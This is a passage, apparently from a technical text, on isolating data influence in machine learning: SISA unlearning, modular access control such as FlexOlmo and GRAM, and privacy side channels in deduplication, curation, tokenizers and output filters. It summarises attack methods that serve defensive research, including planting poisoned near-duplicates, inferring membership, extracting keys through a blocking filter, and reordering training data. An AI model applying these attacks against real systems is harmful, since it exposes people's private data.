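Separate shards also make it easier to delete someone's data. In 2019, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. To delete a sample, the developer removes it from its shard and retrains only that shard's model. With 20 equal shards, this takes about 5% of the work of retraining everything.

Dividing each shard into slices reduces the work further. The program adds the slices to the training one at a time and saves the model's parameters before each addition. If the deleted sample is in the last slice, the program can return to the parameters saved before that slice was added and repeat only the final stage of training.

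The result is exact, in the sense that the developer could have trained the new ensemble without having the sample. This again assumes that the sample was not in the data used to pretrain a shared starting model. The savings shrink when many people ask for deletion at once. Twenty requests spread at random over 20 shards would affect about 64% of the shards on average. As with voting certificates, there is a tradeoff in the number of shards, since using more of them reduces the retraining needed for each deletion but leaves each model with less training data.

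Certified removal, which Guo and colleagues also proposed in 2019, adjusts the existing parameters instead of retraining. In the ten-point fit, the altered sample (10, 0) pulls w from 2 down to 1.48. To remove it, divide the gradient of its loss, 148, by the sum of x² for the other nine samples, 285, and add the result to w:

w = 1.48 + 148/285 = 2.00.

One step gives the exact answer here because the loss is quadratic. For other losses, the step leaves a small error that might still reveal something about the deleted sample, so Guo and colleagues add randomness during the original training to hide this error. Their guarantee resembles differential privacy, since the probability of any resulting model is within a factor of e^ε of its probability after full retraining. But it covers only the samples people ask to delete, so it can require much less noise than protecting every sample from the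 start.

The proof for certified removal requires a loss with a single minimum, as in regularised linear models. It doesn't extend to all the parameters of a neural network, so Guo and colleagues apply it to a final linear layer and take the earlier layers from a model trained on public data or with differential privacy. SISA works with any kind of model, but the developer has to divide the data into shards before training. Certified removal can update a single model trained on all the data.

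## Giving each data source its own parameters

In 2023, Tiwari and colleagues proposed training a separate set of parameters, called an expert module, for each security domain. Each request activates only the modules that the user may access, so the answer can depend on the user's access, whereas a vote among random shards gives everyone the same answer. They call this approach information flow control, a term from computer security for rules about where data may go.

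Suppose the first nine samples of the ten-point fit are public and the tenth, (10, 0), belongs to a confidential project. The developer fits w = 2 to the public samples and freezes it, then trains a second parameter, v, on the project's sample alone:

ŷ = (w + m·v)·x, with m = 1 for users who may access the project and m = 0 for everyone else.

Training moves v to −2. At x = 3, the project's members get 0 and everyone else gets 6. If the project changes its sample, only v changes, so everyone else still gets exactly 6. The members' answer may be poor, though, because v was trained on only one sample.

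A developer could get the same guarantee by training a separate model for every set of domains that a user might be allowed to read, but 50 domains have about 10¹⁵ possible sets. The developer can instead train 50 modules, one per domain, and combine them as needed for each request.

### Choosing modules without forbidden data

Tiwari and colleagues normally activate three modules per request. Running all the permitted modules takes more computation and gave worse predictions in their tests. But the choice of modules can leak information even if every activated module is permitted.

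Suppose a system scores every module's relevance to a request, picks the top two, and then drops any that the user is not allowed to access. If a module trained on a confidential project scores 0.9 and two permitted modules score 0.7 and 0.6, only the module with 0.7 runs. If the project had been about something else, its module might have scored 0.2, and both permitted modules would have run. The answer therefore depends on forbidden data. By asking about a particular company and watching how the answers change, a user might find out that the confidential project is about that company. The system can prevent this by removing forbidden modules before it ranks the rest.

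The scores themselves must also be free of forbidden data. The router in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model learns from the whole training set, so it can't provide this guarantee. Tiwari and colleagues designed three replacements:

- If the user names the relevant domain, the system consults a table showing how well each module predicts text from that domain, and picks the best permitted modules. It returns an error if the user names a forbidden domain.
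- If the user names no domain, the system uses BERT to turn the beginning of the input into a list of 768 numbers. It compares this list with a similar one for each permitted domain.
- A faster version groups the domains into clusters in advance, finds the cluster closest to the input and searches only there.

The second and third methods also give a bonus to domains with more training data, whose modules tend to be better. The adjusted score is

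φ′ = φ + λS,

where φ is the similarity, λ sets the size of the bonus, and S is the domain's share of all the training samples that the user may access. If S were a share of the whole dataset, the size of a forbidden domain could change the ranking.

Tiwari and colleagues describe all three methods as non-interfering, but the third doesn't strictly meet their definition, because forbidden domains help determine the clusters. Suppose each list had only one number, with two permitted domains at 0 and 4 and a forbidden one at 7. Dividing them into two clusters gives {0} and {4, 7}, so an input at 1 activates only the first domain's module. If the forbidden domain moves to 20, the clusters become {0, 4} and {20}, and the same input can activate both permitted modules. For every request, the system recalculates each cluster's centre from the permitted domains, but this doesn't change which domains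 belong to the cluster. The second method avoids the problem, and its search adds no noticeable delay with up to tens of thousands of domains.

### Combining the chosen modules

The system can run the chosen modules separately and average their predictions, giving more weight to modules that predicted the text so far more accurately. If P_j is the probability that module j gave to that text, its weight is

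P_j / (sum of P over the chosen modules).

For example, if two modules assigned probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002 to the text, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If they assign probabilities of 40% and 10% to the next word, the combined probability is 32.5%. The calculation uses only the user's text and permitted modules, so it doesn't introduce a leak.

The other option is to average the modules' parameters and run the model once. This saves computation but was less accurate. On Reddit data, it reduced perplexity by up to 29%, compared with 38% for averaging the predictions.

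The Reddit tests used GPT-2 and treated 50 discussion groups as domains. Tiwari and colleagues tried 500 randomly chosen access policies. A user with access to one domain got 11.5% lower perplexity on average than with the public model, and a user with access to all 50 got 38% lower. An insecure model fine-tuned on all the data lowered perplexity by 48%. The code tests used the OPT model and 79 software repositories. Full access lowered perplexity by 44% to 62%, depending on the programming language, and the insecure model lowered it by about 75%. When users couldn't access the most relevant domain, access to many others made up for most of the loss.

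Each module was an adapter, a few small layers added to each block of the original model. Adapters were at most 0.1% less accurate than modules made by retraining the entire model. With 10,000 domains, the system took at most 1.9% longer than GPT-2 alone and used up to 13% more memory on each GPU. These figures are for three modules running in parallel on three GPUs, so the system also needs about three times the hardware.

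By default, the accuracy tests used the first 10,000 tokens of an input to choose modules, while the speed tests used 100. Some Reddit groups took as many as 8,000 tokens to identify, so a short request that doesn't name a domain may get less suitable modules than the accuracy results suggest.

### Retrieving protected data instead of training on it

A system can also keep protected data out of the parameters entirely. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection of documents for each request and adds relevant passages to the model's input. Wutschitz and colleagues write the answer to a request x from a group of users U as

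f(x, D, U) = g(x, D_U),

where g is a model trained only on public data and D_U contains the documents that everyone in the group may read. No other protected document enters the calculation, so the system satisfies non-interference. As with modules, the search must exclude forbidden documents before ranking the others.

They tested this with GPT-3 on scientific articles, treating each author as a user with access to their own publications. The model received the first 10% of an abstract and predicted the rest. The table shows its perplexity on articles from the publisher Elsevier and the preprint site arXiv.

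| Additional text available to the model | Elsevier | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 12.6 |
| None, after fine-tuning on all the articles | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Articles by a random other author | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| The authors' other articles | 9.71 | 10.6 |
| The rest of the same article | 7.40 | 7.00 |

Retrieval improved predictions when the documents were relevant and made them slightly worse when they weren't. Fine-tuning one model on every article is a weak comparison, because it had little effect on Elsevier abstracts and made predictions worse on arXiv. A better comparison is a separate model for each abstract, fine-tuned on everything its authors could access. On 50 abstracts, with the first quarter of each as input, these models had perplexities of 8.39 for Elsevier and 10.3 for arXiv. Retrieval from the same documents had lower perplexities of 7.77 and 8.00.

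If an employee loses access to a document, a retrieval system can also leave it out of the next search, whereas a model fine-tuned on the document needs retraining. The retrieval system can show which passages it used, so a user can check them before sharing the answer.

Tiwari and colleagues argue that retrieval complements training but doesn't replace it. Longer inputs take more computation to process, which limits how much new material a request can use. Fine-tuning is probably better for learning a style or combining information from a large body of data, and there is no obvious way to use retrieval for tasks such as image classification. Retrieval systems often work better after fine-tuning, but if the developer fine-tunes on protected documents, those documents again influence the shared parameters.

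Retrieval does not prevent poisoning either. An attacker could give a victim access to a false document after deployment, when checks on the training data can no longer catch it. Wutschitz and colleagues suggest giving each document a second label, for trustworthiness. Users could then restrict the system to documents they trust and are allowed to read.

### FlexOlmo

In both methods so far, an operator holds all the data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, describe a language model whose modules come from organisations that don't want to share their data with one another or with the developer. It works as follows:

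1. The developer trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of public text and gives it to every data owner.
2. Each owner builds a model with two modules, both copied from the public model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.
3. The owner freezes one module and all the shared layers, including attention, and trains the other module on 50 billion tokens of its own data.
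4. The developer collects the trained modules and combines them with the public model.

Every owner trains a module to work alongside a frozen copy of the same public module, which helps the private modules work together later. In a smaller test without router tuning, the combined model averaged 46.7 points with this paired training and 38.8 without it.

Normally one training run sets all the router's parameters, but in FlexOlmo each module has its own row of numbers, rᵢ. The owner starts with the average of numerical representations of its documents, then adjusts the row while training the module. The public row stays frozen. For a token represented by x, module i has the score

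rᵢ·x + bᵢ,

where bᵢ is a small negative number that makes the router less likely to choose a private module over the public one. Private modules never compete with one another during training, and this term compensates for that. The developer combines the rows into one router and can later add or remove a module together with its row.

### Results on 31 tasks

Shi and colleagues simulated seven data owners, whose collections were news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. The full model had 37 billion parameters and used 20 billion of them for each token. The table compares it with the public model and, for each kind of task, with the best model trained on a single collection.

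| Task | Public model | Best single-collection model | FlexOlmo without router tuning | FlexOlmo with router tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 52.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 18.6 | 17.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 | 78.2 | 80.7 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 60.1 | 62.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 56.5 | 58.8 | 60.4 |
| Average of all categories | 42.4 | 41.8 | 51.3 | 52.4 |

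The combined model kept most of each specialist's ability and avoided the specialists' weaknesses in other areas. The abstract reports an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model, but the score rose from 42.4 to 52.4, which is only about 24%. For the smaller version, with three private collections, the score rose from 36.9 to 47.8, or about 30%.

In that smaller test, a model trained on the combined data scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation as FlexOlmo, and 51.5 with twice as much. Keeping the collections separate therefore did not lower the score at equal computation, but FlexOlmo scored 3.7 points less than the model with twice the computation, which had used all the data.

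Removing the news module made the full model worse at writing news and had little effect on other tasks. The module was therefore useful mainly for news, but some effects of the news data may have remained in the rest of the model.

### Whether removal is complete

Shi and colleagues require that removing a module guarantees that its data is completely removed. The version without router tuning can meet this requirement if the owners also set the bias terms independently, because each remaining module and row then depends only on its owner's data and the public model. Like any non-interference guarantee, this one doesn't cover copies of the data in the public text or the other collections.

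Tuning the router breaks the guarantee. After combining the modules, the developer can adjust all the router's rows together on 5 billion tokens of public text, some of which should resemble each private collection. To find text that resembles a collection, Shi and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish that collection from public text, then select the public samples it scores as most likely to be private. If an owner's collection changes, the classifier may select different samples, and tuning on them can change every row. When the developer later removes that owner's module and row, the changes to the other rows remain.

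The modules create a second path for the same influence. During tuning, the owner's module helps produce the model's predictions, so its parameters affect the gradients for every other row. Choosing the public samples at random would not prevent this.

The leak is probably narrow. After one module is removed, the router has about 900,000 parameters, compared with billions in the rest of the model, and it only influences which modules process a token. But non-interference requires that there be no leak at all. A developer could restore the guarantee by tuning a separate router for each permitted set of modules, using only those modules and text selected without the other modules' data. With seven owners, there are 128 possible sets. The developer could also skip tuning, which lowers the average score by about one point but improves results in mathematics and code.

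### GRAM

FlexOlmo's developer trains the public model first and adds private modules later. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train everything in one run. They aim to restrict dual-use abilities, such as virology knowledge that could help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. The safest approach is to train separate models, each without some of the sensitive data, but this requires a full training run for each combination of abilities.

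Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small auxiliary module for each sensitive domain to every layer. The general or "core" data train all the shared parameters, which Roland and colleagues call the core. Labels on the data, rather than a learned router, determine which parameters each batch uses and updates:

- A batch from a sensitive domain runs through the core and that domain's module. It always updates the module and also updates the core with probability p_as.
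- A batch of core data always updates the core. With probability p_cr, the program also activates and updates one randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work with or without modules.

After training, the operator switches off the modules that a user may not access.

Roland and colleagues measure the result with a compute ratio. They find the point in an ordinary model's training when its loss on a domain equaled that of the model under test, and divide the computation used up to that point by the computation for the full run. A ratio of 0.6 means the model under test predicts the domain's text as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Even a model that never saw a domain can have a fairly high ratio, because it learns grammar and general knowledge from other text.

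The first test used a 26-million-parameter model and a collection of children's stories, with four topics as restricted domains. The last column shows the ratio for removed topics after brief fine-tuning on those topics.

| Method | Core data | Permitted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models trained on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
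| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Frozen core model with a LoRA adapter per topic | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary model with later unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering on every measure. It also matched filtering in an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each domain had 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of core data. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM needed one.

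Roland and colleagues then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the data in proportion. As size increased, filtered models fell further behind ordinary ones on the removed domains but stayed close to them on core data. GRAM followed the same trend. Larger models probably learn more specialised knowledge, which general text can't supply. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

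At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, the permitted domain. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how the program added up gradients from several small batches before each update. They think that gradients from core data had diluted the modules' updates in smaller runs. To compensate, they had shown the model sensitive data three or four times as often, and they kept doing so after fixing the problem.

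### Why GRAM only approximates isolation

In GRAM, sensitive data can affect the core directly. In the ten-point fit with w = 2, v = 0 and a learning rate of 0.001, the confidential sample (10, 0) has a gradient of 200, which moves v to −0.2. If the program also updates the core, w falls to 1.8, and the prediction an outsider gets at x = 3 falls from 6 to 5.4 even though the module is off.

Training for the 800-million-parameter model used p_as = 0.5 and drew virology text three times as often as normal, so each virology sample would have updated the core about one and a half times on average. The method does not prevent the core from memorising a passage during one of those updates.

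Raising p_as increases shared learning but weakens isolation. In the tests on stories, setting p_as to zero reduced the ratio for removed topics to 0.69, but also reduced the ratios for core data and permitted topics to 0.90 and 0.88. With p_as = 1, the ratios were 0.89 for removed topics, 0.97 for core data and 1.04 for permitted topics.

Even p_as = 0 doesn't provide strict isolation, because core batches sometimes run with a module switched on. Suppose v is −0.2 and the program trains on the public sample (10, 20) with the module active. The prediction is 18, so the update raises w from 2 to 2.02 to correct an error that the confidential data caused. Setting p_cr to zero as well would prevent this, but the core then works less well when modules are active. In a test with p_cr = 0 and p_as = 0.3, the core's ratio on core data was 0.98 with the modules off and 0.87 with one on. Roland and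 colleagues varied one setting at a time, so they didn't measure how well GRAM works with both at zero.

The fine-tuning tests also have limits. For the larger models, the simulated attacker had about 500,000 tokens from each removed domain. The researchers expect that an attacker with much more data could partly restore an ability even in a model trained on filtered data. Compute ratios also average over many texts. A low ratio shows that a model is worse at virology in general, which was the researchers' goal, but one confidential passage could remain in the core without affecting the ratio.

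A developer who needs a guarantee can instead train the core only on general data, freeze it and add a separate LoRA adapter for each domain. The core then never learns from restricted data, as in the method of Tiwari and colleagues. On core data, separate adapters did clearly worse than GRAM in the tests on stories, but about equally well at 800 million parameters. GRAM did better when several modules were active at once, whereas combined LoRA adapters interfered with one another.

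GRAM also did better when half the training data lacked labels. Its ratio for removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering and LoRA, which treated unlabelled text as core data. GRAM used unlabelled text to train the core and all the modules together. Roland and colleagues suggest that the modules had already specialised on labelled text and so absorbed most of what the model learned from similar unlabelled text. GRAM may therefore be more useful than a strict method when labels are unreliable, because a strict guarantee covers only data that the developer has assigned to the right domain.

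### Modular post-training

Training a model to follow instructions or use tools makes it harder to keep the shared layers frozen. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended FlexOlmo's approach to this later training. They started with a 7-billion-parameter assistant, then trained modules separately for mathematics, code, tool use and safety.

With the shared layers frozen, the tool-use module scored 20.3 on tool use, barely above the 19.6 of a model without that training. The special tokens that mark a tool call were new to the model, and the frozen layers couldn't learn them. Unfreezing the input and output layers raised the score to 46.4. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model made no progress until the researchers unfroze all the shared layers, including attention.

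Training each module therefore produced a different version of the shared layers. The researchers averaged these versions, then trained a router on 5% of the instruction data from all four domains. Both steps mix the domains. If one domain's training moved a shared parameter by 0.8 and the other three left it unchanged, the average moves by 0.2. Deleting that domain's module does not undo this 0.2 change. To remove the domain completely, the developer would have to average the other three versions again and retrain the router without that domain's data.

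The combined model scored 49.1 on average, compared with 31.3 for the original assistant. A single model retrained on all the new data scored 47.8, or 50.5 if the developer also repeated an earlier stage of training. But the combined model was worse at chat than the original, scoring 38.7 instead of 48.9.

Developers can also replace one module without retraining the others, which Morrison and colleagues present as a practical advantage. Switching to a better code module raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed no other category's score by more than 1.9. Stable average scores don't establish that the switch left other subjects unaffected, because many individual answers could still have changed.

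### Separation in ordinary models

Roland and colleagues' results suggest that, without special training, it is hard to isolate the parts of a model that learned from a particular domain and switch them off. They applied MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model's predictions less certain on chosen topics, to a model trained normally on all the stories. The compute ratio for those topics fell to 0.84, but fine-tuning on 128 sequences from each topic restored it to 0.98. Fine-tuning also reversed most of the unlearning in the 800-million-parameter model, so the knowledge had apparently remained in the parameters.

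Adding modules isn't enough to isolate the data if the core also learns from all of it. When p_as was 1, every restricted batch updated both the core and its own module. Fine-tuning then raised the ratio for removed topics from 0.89 to 0.97, almost the same as for the ordinary model after unlearning.

Ordinary mixture-of-experts models already contain separate modules, but Roland and colleagues cite earlier findings that the routers in these models don't reliably separate data by domain. They also cite a 2025 experiment that trained a network to form clusters that interacted little. The clusters became simpler but did not specialise more by task. These tests cover only a few methods, and a better method might find more structure. But even a module that handled only virology at the end of training could have affected the others earlier, because they all trained together.

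### Guarantees and costs

The table compares the methods for a user who is not allowed to access a particular domain. "Strict" means the domain's data cannot affect the answers the user receives, assuming the labels are correct and the public model has not already learned from that data.

| Method | What users share | Strict? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each set of permitted domains | A public starting model | Yes | Up to 2^m models for m domains |
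| Separate adapters, compared directly with the input | A frozen public model | Yes | Several modules run for each request |
| Separate adapters, grouped into clusters | A frozen public model and clusters that depend on all domains | No | As above, with a faster search |
| Retrieval | A public model | Yes, if the search excludes forbidden documents first | A search and a longer input for each request |
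| FlexOlmo without router tuning | A frozen public model | Yes, if owners set the bias terms independently | 20 billion active parameters instead of 7 billion |
| FlexOlmo with router tuning | As above, plus jointly tuned router rows | No | As above, plus tuning on 5 billion tokens |
| GRAM | A core that restricted data also update | No | Reliance on tests instead of proof |
| Modular post-training | Averaged shared layers and a jointly trained router | No | Another large module for each domain |

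None of these methods protects samples within one domain from each other, because those samples all train the same module or, with retrieval, can enter the same input. A poisoned sample can still affect everyone with access to its domain, and those users may be able to extract other people's text. Shi and colleagues gave FlexOlmo the first 32 tokens of documents from the mathematics collection and generated ten continuations of each. With the mathematics module active, it closely reproduced 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for the public model. A model trained only on that collection reproduced 1.6%.

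A data owner who sends a module to the operator who assembles them also takes this risk, because the operator can study the module's parameters directly. For private or sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training the module with differential privacy. This would limit each sample's influence inside the domain, but the module would learn less, especially if the domain were small.

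## Influence through the rest of the pipeline

Separate modules confine a data owner's influence only if no other part of the pipeline spreads it. Before training starts, developers usually remove duplicates, filter out poor samples, build a tokenizer and choose settings such as the learning rate. Many of these steps compare samples from different people. A proof about DP-SGD doesn't cover these steps because it applies only from the point where the training program receives the dataset to the point where it outputs the parameters.

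If D is the data as collected, F the steps before training and M the training procedure, the final model is M(F(D)). If changing one unit of D can change up to s units of F(D), group privacy multiplies ε by s. If F handles every unit separately, by a rule fixed in advance, s is 1 and the guarantee carries over. Steps after training can't weaken differential privacy unless they use the data again.

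### One sample that deletes others

Removing duplicates usually helps privacy, but it also makes the survival of one sample depend on which others are present.

Suppose a filter represents each sample as a point and treats two points as duplicates if they are at most 1.2 apart. The points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) are all at least 1.41 apart, so the filter keeps all four. A new sample at (0, 0) is at a distance of 1 from each of them. If the filter keeps the point with the most duplicates and deletes the rest, only (0, 0) remains. The datasets with and without the new sample therefore differ in one sample before filtering and five after it. If training has a guarantee of ε = 1 per sample, the guarantee for the new sample is only ε = 5, and the permitted ratio of probabilities rises from 2.7 to 148.

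The same filter undermines voting certificates, which assume that one added sample changes only one shard. If the four deleted samples belonged to four shards and the added sample went to a fifth, five models could change their votes. A vote of 15 to 5 could become a tie, so its certified radius would fall from 4 to 0.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed how an attacker can exploit this dependence in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. They define a privacy side channel as a component around the model that lets an attacker learn far more than the model alone would reveal. They studied four kinds: training data filters, input preprocessing, output filters and user query filters.

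To find out whether a photograph of a ship is in the training set, an attacker can add a copy labelled "truck". The deduplication filter ignores labels, so if it deletes every copy of a repeated image, the mislabelled copy survives only when the original is absent. The attacker then checks whether the model has learned the wrong label. This is easier than detecting the original, because a mislabelled image affects the model more strongly.

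Some filters keep one copy from each group of near-duplicates. Against these filters, the attacker makes several altered images that resemble the target but not one another, like the four outer points in the example. The tested filter compared numerical representations of the images, with a similarity threshold of 0.9. The attacker aimed for altered images with a similarity of 0.9 to the target and 0.81 to one another. The table shows how many members the attacks identified on CIFAR-10 when they wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members.

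| Deduplication | Poisoned images per target | Members identified |
|---|---|---|
| None (the mislabelling attack from *Truth Serum*) | 8 | 30.5% |
| Exact copies, all deleted | 1 | 99.6% |
| Exact copies, one kept | 1 | 45.6% |
| Near-duplicates, one kept | 8 | 96.0% |

The attacker needs to know roughly how the filter works, but a single mislabelled exact copy works against most versions of the filter. Debenedetti and colleagues also describe a text version of the attack, in which the attacker knows a medical form except for one word, such as the diagnosis. For each possible word, the attacker plants passages that the filter reduces to a recognisable string only if that word is correct, then checks which string the model assigns the highest probability.

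They then tested deduplication followed by DP-SGD. They added 256 near-duplicates of one CIFAR-10 image, so that including or omitting that image changed 256 samples after filtering. For stated ε values of 1, 1.5 and 3, their attack gave lower bounds of 7.5, 17 and 22 on the true ε of the whole system. Counting errors on the 128 models they trained could support a lower bound of only about 4, so the larger figures presumably depend on assumptions about how the attack's scores are distributed. The underlying problem exists whatever the exact figures, because DP-SGD's stated ε applies to a difference of one sample in the filtered data, and here the filtered data differed in 256.

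Defences against poisoning can open a similar channel. FoolsGold, a rule for federated learning, gives less weight to contributors whose updates resemble one another, because similar updates may come from one attacker with several accounts. In a small test, an attacker joined the training with photographs of a person who also appeared in a target contributor's data. If the target was taking part, FoolsGold suppressed both contributors' updates, and the model stopped improving on the attacker's photographs. The attacker could use this to detect the target's participation with 85% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for a strong attack that didn't exploit FoolsGold.

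### Three ways to repair a preprocessing step

Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, describe three remedies. A developer can base the pre-processing step on public data, make it differentially private, or leave it unchanged and calculate the privacy loss it causes.

The third remedy works well when one sample can change others only slightly. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records, of which at most ten lack a value, and the program fills each gap with the average of the known values. One changed record moves that average a little. For an analysis protected by Laplace noise, under some simplifying assumptions, the bound is

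ε × (1 + 2p/(n − p)),

where n is the number of records and p the number of gaps. Here it raises ε by only 2%. Deduplication costs far more because it removes whole samples. If no group of near-duplicates has more than five members, one changed sample can affect ten others, and the corresponding bound is 11ε.

These bounds hold only if every possible dataset meets the stated limits. Hu and colleagues point out that one added sample could delete all the others, as in the example with four outer points, and then their bound is no better than group privacy. A program can first run a private test of whether its dataset is far from such extreme cases, and stop if it isn't. Hu and colleagues worked this out in detail for a different step, dimensionality reduction.

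Developers can also remove duplicates only within one person's data, or compare each sample with a fixed public list. Neither method makes one person's samples depend on another's, but copies shared between people remain. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend ordinary deduplication for web-scale data, because they consider repeated text a greater risk than their attack. Ordinary deduplication should reduce memorisation, but a developer who uses it can't quote the ε from DP-SGD as a guarantee for the collected data.

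### Filters that learn what to keep

Many developers select training data with a learned score. The score may be learned from a small set of private examples that represent the intended use. Those examples can then influence the model even though it trains only on the public samples that score well. FlexOlmo's router tuning selected public text in a similar way.

Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *Curation Leaks*, attacked two selection methods on a public pool of 12.8 million captioned images. One method scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private image. Suppose a public image has a similarity of 0.9 to private image A and 0.6 to private image B, and the method keeps images that score above 0.8. It keeps the public image if A is in the private set and discards it if only B is, so the list of selected images reveals whether A is in the set.

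The other method, TRAK, uses gradients to estimate how useful a public sample would be for each private one, then averages the estimates. Averaging hides individual samples well only when the private set is large. When the private set held 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the attacker could see the scores, the attacks identified 98.4% of members under the similarity method and 100% under TRAK, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

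Attacking only the final model was harder. The attacker planted public images that the program would select only if a particular private image was present, with captions that would leave a detectable trace in the model. With 100 private satellite images, the attack identified up to 21.4% of members under the similarity method. Wahdany and colleagues confirmed separately that such captions leave a trace, then counted how often the program selected the planted images. They did not train a new model for every test.

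Most private images, including 98% of those in one medical dataset, were safe under the similarity method because they weren't the closest match for any public image. Deleting the exposed images doesn't solve the problem, because other images then become the closest matches. Adding noise helps. At ε = 100, which gives no meaningful formal protection, the attacks on scores identified 5.4% of members under the similarity method and 33.2% under TRAK. At ε = 10, they did little better than guessing. Wahdany and colleagues leave to future work a full study of how this noise affects the quality of the selected data.

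A developer can avoid the problem by training the quality filter on public examples. If the filter uses protected data and has its own guarantee, and training uses the same data, the developer has to add the filter's ε to the ε for training.

### Tokenizers

A tokenizer divides text into the tokens that a language model processes. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. As a simplification, a string becomes a token if it occurs at least θ times:

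count in the other data + count in one source ≥ θ.

Suppose θ is 1,000 and a username occurs 400 times on one website and 700 times elsewhere. It becomes a token only if the developer included that website. Common words would become tokens anyway, so they are not evidence that any single source was included. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) uses this model to explain why rare tokens provide most of the evidence of membership and the order of the merges adds little.

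Companies often publish their tokenizers so that customers can check how many tokens they are paying for. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether a tokenizer reveals which websites it was trained on. They trained tokenizers on half of 4,133 websites and tried to identify which half. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the best attack reached an AUC of 0.771 and identified 35% of the included websites at a false-positive rate of 1%. With 80,000 tokens, the figures were 0.693 and 27%. Larger vocabularies leak more because they include rarer strings. Larger websites were also easier to identify. The attack targets whole websites, so these results are little evidence about whether a single page could be identified.

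Deleting rare tokens reduced the leakage but made the tokenizer less efficient. Jain and colleagues tested this defence and three others against attackers who knew about them. The other three were deleting tokens distinctive of particular websites, randomising the order of merges, and limiting how much each website could contribute. At realistic vocabulary sizes, the attack still did better than guessing against all four. When a tokenizer lacks an expected token, it breaks that string into unusual fragments, which the attacker can also detect.

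The data used to build a tokenizer also influences training. If text from one website causes a username to become a single token, every document containing that name is encoded in fewer tokens. When a program joins documents and cuts them into sequences of 1,024 tokens, the shorter encodings can shift later boundaries and change many sequences. Adding a single document at the start can do the same. A guarantee that limits the influence of one sequence doesn't cover such changes.

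The simplest remedy is to build the tokenizer from public text, or reuse one built without the protected data, and to place sequence boundaries separately for each person's data. A private procedure would need to add noise to each choice of merge and account for perhaps 200,000 of them. Limiting each website's contribution would reduce the noise required but would not provide differential privacy by itself.

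### Settings chosen on the data

Developers commonly train several models with different hyperparameters, such as learning rates or clipping lengths, and keep the one that scores best. If they choose it using protected data, the choice can reveal something about those data. A choice among 20 settings carries little information, at most 4.3 bits, but *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) shows that a few outliers can noticeably change the best settings.

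According to *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024), researchers still often tune a private method exhaustively and count the privacy loss of only one run. If each of 20 runs has ε = 1, simple addition gives ε = 20, but the privacy loss can be much lower if only the best run is released. *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024) cites a method by Liu and Talwar that makes the whole selection 3ε-private, which is ε = 3 here. The method draws the number of runs at random, so a developer can't stop when a good result appears. For a moderate number of runs, careful accounting of every run can give an even better bound. Choosing the settings on public data adds no privacy loss.

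### Filters on a model's answers

Some systems block any output that matches the training data. The filter checks those data for every answer, so the model's guarantee doesn't cover the filter. An attacker can test whether a passage was in the training data by repeating it in the prompt until any capable model would continue it. If the system doesn't continue it, the filter probably blocked the answer, which suggests that the passage was in the training data. If the system produces a long passage verbatim, that passage wasn't in the data the filter checks.

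Debenedetti and colleagues added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to such a filter for the open model GPT-Neo. Their attack recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries on average. The model had never trained on the keys, so they had no influence on its parameters, and even perfect isolation during training wouldn't have protected them. Query filters that compare requests across users create a related problem after deployment, because a rejected request can reveal that another user sent something similar.

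### The order of the data

Someone who controls the order of training can alter a model without changing any sample. In the ten-point fit, suppose the tenth sample is (10, 0) and the program updates w after each sample, with a learning rate of 0.01. That sample always moves w to exactly 0, because

w − 0.01 × 10 × (10w − 0) = 0.

If the sample comes last, the model predicts 0 at x = 3. If it comes first, the other nine samples raise w to 1.98, and the prediction is 5.93. Smaller learning rates weaken the effect of order but don't remove it.

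In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who controls part of the data-loading system, such as the storage software. The attacker can't see the model, so they train a substitute on the same batches and use its losses to rank the samples. They can then reorder the existing batches or sort the samples into new batches, for example from the lowest loss to the highest. The table shows test accuracy for four ways of ordering by loss.

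| Dataset | Normal order | Batches reordered | Samples sorted into new batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 90.5% | 78–80% | 26–31% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 75.6% | 51–54% | 18–31% |
| AG News (text) | 90.9% | 90–92% | 57–89% |

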